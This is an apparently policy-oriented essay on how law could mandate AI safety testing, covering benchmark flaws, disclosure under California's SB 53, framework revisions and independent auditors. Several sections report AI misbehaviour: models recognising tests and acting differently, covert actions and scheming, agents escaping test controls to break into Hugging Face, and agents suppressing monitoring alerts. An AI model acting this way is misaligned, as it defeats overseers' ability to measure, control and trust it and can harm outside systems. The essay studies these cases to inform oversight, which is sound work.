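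In Alder's case, a score above 50% on the virology questions in a proper test would be a reason for concern, but it would not prove that novices could use the model to make a pathogen. Even a low score from a well-run test would not show whether the model could help in ways the questions did not cover.

Hacking tests are more closely related to harm than biology tests are, because the task is nearly the same as the harmful act. A model that breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network has shown an ability that an attacker could use. This makes hacking a better candidate for an early legal standard, though it also makes the tests more dangerous to run.

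A pass mark is partly a policy choice, like a speed limit. A government can defend a somewhat arbitrary pass mark if the test reliably separates models above it from models below it. Neither METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol nor the biology trial could separate models that reliably. Hong and colleagues add that experts have not agreed on how much help to a novice would be "meaningful", so legislators would have to set the pass mark with little guidance.

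### Alignment evaluations

An alignment evaluation measures a tendency, which is harder to define than an ability because it can change with the setting. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that when the UK AI Security Institute tested how much a model would flatter its users, the results differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their messages as questions. A legal standard would have to specify which phrasing counted, and a developer could then train its model to behave well with that phrasing.

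The test itself can also change a model's behaviour. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than their predecessors.

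A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act on it. The best-known evidence that recognition affects behaviour comes from a 2025 study in which Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to act covertly, for instance by hiding information from users. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the training also made the models' reasoning show more awareness of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested and decreased when they inserted it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

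Later results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of openly available models. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% of the others. The gap could have another cause, because the most obviously dangerous instructions may also look the most like tests. *SayDo* found that mentioning a test had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test but carried out the instruction anyway.

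The effect of the test setting varies between models, so a regulator can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model schemes in 5% of tests and the rule allows 10%. If the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the true rate is 25% and the model should have failed. Repeating the test would not reveal the error, because every run would have the same flaw. Testers would have to compare the model's behaviour in test-like and realistic conditions, but some tests have no realistic counterpart.

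If a legal pass mark required only a low rate of misbehaviour, the models that were best at hiding it could pass. METR found open misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR said it might become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. It said a traditional test before release could not settle whether it had, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

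These evaluations are more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a model deceives its testers, that is evidence of a problem even if nobody knows how often it would happen in real use. A law could require a developer to investigate such a result without treating a clean result as proof of safety. It would also have to require the tests, or developers would have a reason to avoid testing.

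### How quickly a fixed test goes out of date

Two coding benchmarks show what can happen to a test that a whole industry relies on. They measure programming skill, not danger, but OpenAI has used results from such benchmarks to inform safety decisions.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems that software engineers had already checked for errors in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it reviewed, which were ones that an OpenAI model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. Many of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions for not matching a detail the instructions never mentioned, such as the name of a function.

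The leading models that OpenAI examined had also seen some of the problems or solutions in training. The flawed problems made up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had not seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%. A law that set a danger threshold of 90% would have partly tested how much of the benchmark a model had memorised.

OpenAI recommended that other developers use a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these problems were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation about five months after making it. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken problems, while human engineers found 249.

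SWE-Bench Pro was close to saturation within a year of its release in September 2025, meaning that the best models scored too high for the benchmark to separate them well. It also shows that repeatable results can be misleading. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the center's staff reproduced OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.4. The scores matched even though nearly a third of the benchmark's problems were faulty.

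Major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and carry out, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A bill that named SWE-Bench Pro in March 2026, on OpenAI's advice, would probably still have been in committee when OpenAI withdrew that advice.

### When the test causes the harm

A good test of hacking ability gives real tools to a model without its usual safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep such a test off the internet. They then broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's investigation found that roughly 700 AI agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, the Washington Examiner reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

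Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on 27 June, but they decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. Tondapu notes in *Is AI slipping beyond human control?* that Anthropic and another company both described unusual conditions, including reduced safeguards and weak or misconfigured test environments.

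Government testers have had problems too. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* says that agents in a UK AI Security Institute evaluation took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given them internet access. After it detected unusual data transfers, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, and found no resulting harm. Moving tests from companies to the state would not remove the danger of unauthorised actions, though a quick shutdown can limit it.

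A legal duty to test would lead to more tests like these, especially if it required testers to remove safeguards, as the EU's Code sometimes does. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, compares the Hugging Face incident to the unproven theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government and follow containment rules. A law that requires dangerous AI tests needs similar rules:

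- Testers should isolate the model from the internet and other company systems, with stricter isolation when they remove more safeguards.
- Someone outside the testing team should monitor the test and have the authority to stop it.
- The tester should quickly notify the regulator and anyone affected if a model gets out.
- The rules should apply equally to developers, independent evaluators and government bodies.

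A sealed environment is less like real use and may be easier for a model to recognise as a test. A regulator might allow limited internet access when a test needs it, but the tester should have to justify the access in advance.

### Three ways to draft the rule

Legislators can write a testing standard around a particular test, the quality of the developer's evidence, or the process that the developer follows.

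| Approach | What the law might say | Main advantage | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named test | Run a specified virology test and treat a score above 50% as dangerous | Companies know what to do, and officials can compare results | Developers train for the test, or the law still requires it after experts have abandoned it |
| Quality of evidence | Show that the model does not give novices substantial help with pathogens, using evidence that meets set criteria | Developers can adopt better methods without a change in the law | Officials accept a polished but weak argument, or experts fight over every case |
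| Process with periodic revision | Test for listed dangers at set stages, using methods that an agency updates | Requirements can change as the science does | Companies complete the steps without learning much, or the agency updates its methods late |

A law that names a specific test is the easiest kind to enforce, but it is also the most exposed to the problems of the coding benchmarks. China already sets pass marks, so officials can run such a system, but each provider there writes its own questions. If every developer used the same questions, the answers would be more likely to leak into training data. A regulator could keep the questions secret, but then outsiders couldn't scrutinize them.

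METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol would fit well under a rule about the quality of evidence. METR gave all three estimates, explained why it trusted none of them and cited other evidence for its conclusion. Such a rule would count its openness about the uncertainty in its favor. If the law had instead named a test with a 40-hour limit, the parties would have argued over which estimate was the official one.

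This evidence can take the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The EU Code's requirements for rigorous tests follow a similar approach. But someone has to read the argument critically, and a regulator with few experts could miss a poor test behind a well-written safety case as easily as behind a score of 31%. A law could help by requiring developers to state what their tests could not show.

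A process rule can cover more of a model's life than a single test before release. In Tech Policy Press, a writer who helped set up NIST's AI safety work compares current AI evaluation to testing a computer chip only at the end of the production line. Chipmakers also measure at each step, so they can find where a fault arose while there is still time to act. Tests during development would have been more relevant to the Hugging Face break-in than a pre-release test, because the main model involved was for internal research only.

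Regulators would have to revise mandated tests often. American chemicals law requires the EPA to review its test protocols at least once a year, but OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro after about five months. An AI regulator would need the power to suspend a broken test between reviews.

Legislators can combine the three approaches. A statute could list the dangers, set criteria for evidence and let an agency publish a list of tests that normally meet those criteria. A developer could use a listed test or show that another was at least as good, and the agency could quickly remove a test that proved inadequate. The main risk is that developers and officials would treat the listed tests as sufficient in every case.

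### Should legislators wait for better tests?

The case for waiting is that a bad legal standard can be worse than none. An official pass may persuade customers and governments that a model is safe even if the test could not have shown that it was dangerous. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and a mandate could keep them running outdated tests instead of developing better ones. More testing also creates more chances for a test's contents to leak.

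Supporters of a mandate reply that companies already use these tests to help decide whether to release a model, so outsiders should be able to ask how sound the results are. If governments wait for better tests, they argue, companies will keep using the weak ones without any outside check.

They can also argue that better tests will not appear unless somebody has to pay for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. A legal duty would impose the cost of testing on every developer and give evaluators a reason to invest in larger trials. Drug law worked roughly this way, because the duty to test came before the modern clinical trial.

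But a mandate mainly creates demand for tests that satisfy the regulator, so if the regulator accepts easy tests, companies will buy them. Officials would need the power to reject poor tests, as they have in drug law. Otherwise, the mandate could produce many more evaluations like Alder's.

The argument for waiting is strongest against requiring models to pass an alignment evaluation, because a good result might only mean that the model recognised the test. It is much weaker against requiring alignment evaluations to be run and their methods reported, since researchers need that information to learn which results they can trust.

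## Does disclosure lead to adequate testing, and who should check?

Disclosure laws have made it easier to see what frontier developers promise and when they may have broken a promise. So far, there is little evidence that they have led to better tests. California has relied on disclosure since January 2026 and is now considering whether to require that licensed outsiders test the models. Those outsiders would have to stay independent of companies that may pay them and that control their access to the models.

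### The case for disclosure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, based its recommendations on "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning in their Carnegie study of SB 53. They describe an evidence dilemma in which legislators who act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law lets companies, which hold much of the expertise, choose the tests, and it gives legislators evidence for writing better rules later. Developers can also drop a faulty benchmark without waiting for the law to change.

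*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside can check them. It argues that the incentive to mislead is still weak because published promises leave a record that regulators could use if a claim later proved false, but this depends on someone discovering that the claim was false.

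Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but say California must still strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports.

### The case against relying on it

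Critics of SB 53 quote the same California report. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites its statement that "transparency alone is insufficient", which the report supports with the example of tobacco companies that distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. The group warns that without outside verification, officials may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

The developer also chooses the test. Alder's score of 31% on its virology questions looks reassuring in a published summary, but a rival that ran a harder test might have to publish a worse score for a safer model.

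A company that looks hard for problems and publishes them also gives journalists, customers and prosecutors more material to use against it than a company that doesn't look. Two disputes from SB 53's first year, over a coding model and over the break-in at Hugging Face, suggest that this worry is realistic.

### How safety frameworks change

Under SB 53, a developer's framework is the standard the state can hold it to, so how developers revise these frameworks matters. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each material change, Zhu asked whether a reader of only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

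A reader relying on a company's account of a revision would usually not learn of a material change. Eight of the revisions came with an account, and those accounts did not identify 252 of 392 material changes (64%). For about half of the 252, the account named the commitment or its general subject but did not make clear what had changed. For the rest, it gave no indication of the change. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

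Most changes to existing commitments made them weaker. Of 306 such changes, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Companies' accounts of the changes left out 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

Some of the lost commitments concerned testing. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. The next version dropped the figure and the dates, but the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. Its next version kept only an optional clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

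SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification when it materially changes its framework, but this does not seem to have made revisions clearer. The share of unidentified changes was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few cases. The two groups also contain different companies, with OpenAI only in the earlier one and Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver only in the later one.

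The coding is another weakness of the study. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of it and for the reliability checks, although Anthropic is one of the companies studied, and no second person coded the documents independently. The models' coding differed from Zhu's fairly often on whether an account had announced a change fully or only in part. The finding about weakening is more robust, since the figure stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out.

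Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would meet most of this requirement. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, to version 3.0. Its account of that revision failed to identify 58 of 86 material changes.

A developer can weaken its safety commitments without weakening its tests. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, criticised Anthropic for retreating from its commitment to pause development in version 3.0 of its safety policy, but praised its evaluations of autonomous research and scheming. It also described OpenAI's external testing as strong. No study appears to have measured whether developers' tests became more rigorous after SB 53 took effect.

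### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes the model as the company's first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability, but says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it reached that level.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its framework required for such a model. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law.

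OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to a model that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure it.

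The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In October, the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentioned that the state was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law in general. As of early December, no official finding on GPT-5.3-Codex appears to be public.

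Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, a framework does little to bind a company that can decide what an unclear promise means in the same document that accompanies the release. But disclosure worked to the extent that it made the Midas Project's accusation possible, since OpenAI had published both the framework and the "High" rating.

The case also shows how candour can backfire. OpenAI applied the rating without proof that the model had reached the threshold, and the accusation arose from that rating. A company that waited for definitive evidence might have faced no complaint.

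### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

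The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, although its allegations sound like a case under SB 53, which is much newer. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. SB 53's maximum penalty is 400 times as high. Under the older laws, however, a judge can order a company to change its practices and give up profits.

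SB 53 may also have been a poor fit for the Hugging Face incident, in which nobody was hurt. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law sets a high bar for reporting incidents. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured.

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state got that figure during an investigation in which it had served subpoenas. Bonta also alleges that the company mostly answered with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, California needed more than SB 53's reporting duties to find out how often OpenAI's tests had gone wrong, and it still lacked the details.

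OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri, quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, had worked constructively with the attorney general, and was being singled out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

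Some of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI. He cited its report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its research paper that found more capable models harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude it is safer not to publish such findings. Legislators can weaken the incentive to withhold them by making the reports compulsory, or by counting prompt disclosure toward a lower penalty.

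### Auditing a company and testing a model

People who call for "independent audits" don't always specify what they want auditors to check. An auditor can examine whether a company kept its promises, whether those promises were good enough, or what the model can do.

| Check | What the checker needs | What it would find at Alder | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its own framework? | The framework, test records and interviews with staff | Staff tested the customer version, which is a breach only if the framework promised another version | A framework that promises too little |
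| Are the framework and its tests adequate? | The same material, and experts who can judge the methods | The score counts refusals as ignorance | A fault in the results that shows up only when someone repeats the test |
| What can the model do? | Access to the model with few safeguards, computing power and time | How well the model answers when it doesn't refuse | What the company does with the result, and dangers nobody tested for |

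Illinois's audit, which begins in 2028, will check whether a company follows its own framework. It is the cheapest of the three checks and the easiest to defend in court, because the auditor doesn't need to decide how dangerous a model is.

### California's verifiers and auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that provide for AI verifiers and auditors, though no one is required to use them yet. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reproduces the state's descriptions of both. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, provides for "independent verification organizations", which can assess how safe an AI system or model is. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry for auditors who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

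Neither law appears to require a frontier developer to hire anyone. Newsom raised that possibility in an executive order on 18 September. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the ideas he asked experts to consider, including verifiers based inside the laboratories and outside verification of the frameworks and risk assessments that SB 53 requires. The order also set deadlines for the new laws, which Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives as 1 May 2027 for the criteria verifiers must meet and 1 December 2027 for the main work on the registry.

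The state published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. Four outside experts advised on it: Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman. They recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that licensed verifiers would turn those standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings.

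This would move California from duties developers set for themselves to a mandated evaluation standard. It would also divide the work sensibly, because the legislature would not have to name a benchmark and developers could not choose an easy one. Its effect would depend heavily on whether different verifiers turned the same standard into equally demanding tests. The legislature would also have to decide whether a bad result blocks a release. Separately, officials could order an immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

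The recommendations are not binding. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January. He mentioned incident reporting and shutdown powers.

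### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

An embedded evaluator could watch tests during development, when the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare break-in happened. But the company can withdraw a voluntary invitation, and evaluators who work beside its staff every day may come to share their assumptions. Boeing employees acting for the aviation regulator were in a similar position when they failed to pass on an alarming simulator result.

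### Paid by the companies they test

Evaluators usually depend on developers for contracts, access or both. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs so that the labs keep working with them. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that METR receives computing credits from the companies whose models it studies.

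Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for a favourable rating. She told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. California's experts suggested that state officials might assign evaluators to companies. Assignment addresses shopping around more directly, because a pool stops developers from paying their evaluators individually but may still let them choose friendly ones.

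Neither reform guarantees evaluators access. In September more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. The signatories also wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control. If a contract lets a developer approve the published report, the developer can keep unfavourable findings confidential. Under the Californian proposal, regulators would get the full findings, but the public might see only part of them, to protect trade secrets and information that could help an attacker.

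A researcher who gets around a model's safeguards without permission may lose their account or face a lawsuit. A developer has a reason to keep an evaluator's task narrow, because the evaluator's report could become evidence in a case like Bonta's. A statute can protect good-faith researchers and set the scope of the evaluation, so that neither the protection nor the scope depends on negotiation.

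Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed only to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can prevent tests that companies run for show. Both may be right, since a strong law raises the minimum even if companies do no more than that.

### Private evaluators or government testers?

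A government tester doesn't rely on the developer for future contracts, and it may be able to use classified information. But government testers face political pressure, and in the United States and Britain they still need the developer's consent. Hatheway notes that the US testing centre, CAISI, describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and argues that its evaluations are not independent of industry influence. She would prefer a network of research institutes in universities and non-profit organisations, with stable funding and their own computing power.

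Both kinds of tester compete with the laboratories for staff. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States go straight into the private sector. Paul Roetzer, who runs the AI education company SmarterX, guesses that the country has at most about 500 top-tier AI researchers and doubts that any would leave a laboratory to work for the government. He may be too pessimistic, since Britain's institute has tested more than 30 models. Much of the work also needs other skills. Uplift studies need biologists and statisticians, and checking whether a company ran the tests it promised requires careful auditors more than top AI researchers.

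Government staff and licensed private evaluators could divide the work according to their strengths. Government staff could run the tests that depend on secret information and check a sample of the private evaluators' work, while the private evaluators run the remaining tests.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, argues that governments should regulate AI companies as organisations and stop regulating individual models. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarises his essay "What Should Be Done", which he wrote in June 2026 after the government restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. He thinks models change too fast for the law to define them. He would make the states' framework requirements federal and have private auditors check each laboratory against its own framework. The auditors would also examine how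 each laboratory manages the use of AI to build more capable AI. The government would certify the auditors, as it licenses accountants, and would not review models itself.

Ball says a developer earns back the cost of training a model in the first few months of broad availability, so each week spent waiting for an official decision threatens its business. His approach also suits dangers that arise before release, because an auditor can examine how a company isolates its experiments even if the model never goes on sale.

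The obvious objection is that nobody outside the company would have to test the model. If Alder promised only 200 virology questions in its framework, an auditor could truthfully certify that Alder had asked them. Ball's auditors would check a laboratory against a document it wrote itself, whereas the financial auditors Ball compares them to check a company's accounts against standards the company did not write and examine a sample of the underlying transactions.

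A law could remedy this by setting minimum standards for frameworks and requiring auditors to repeat a sample of the company's tests on the model. An auditor who reran even 20 of Alder's questions on a version without refusals would probably discover that the original score was misleading. This approach would keep Ball's focus on the organisation and avoid a government review of every release, but auditors would have to be able to run the tests as well as read the records.
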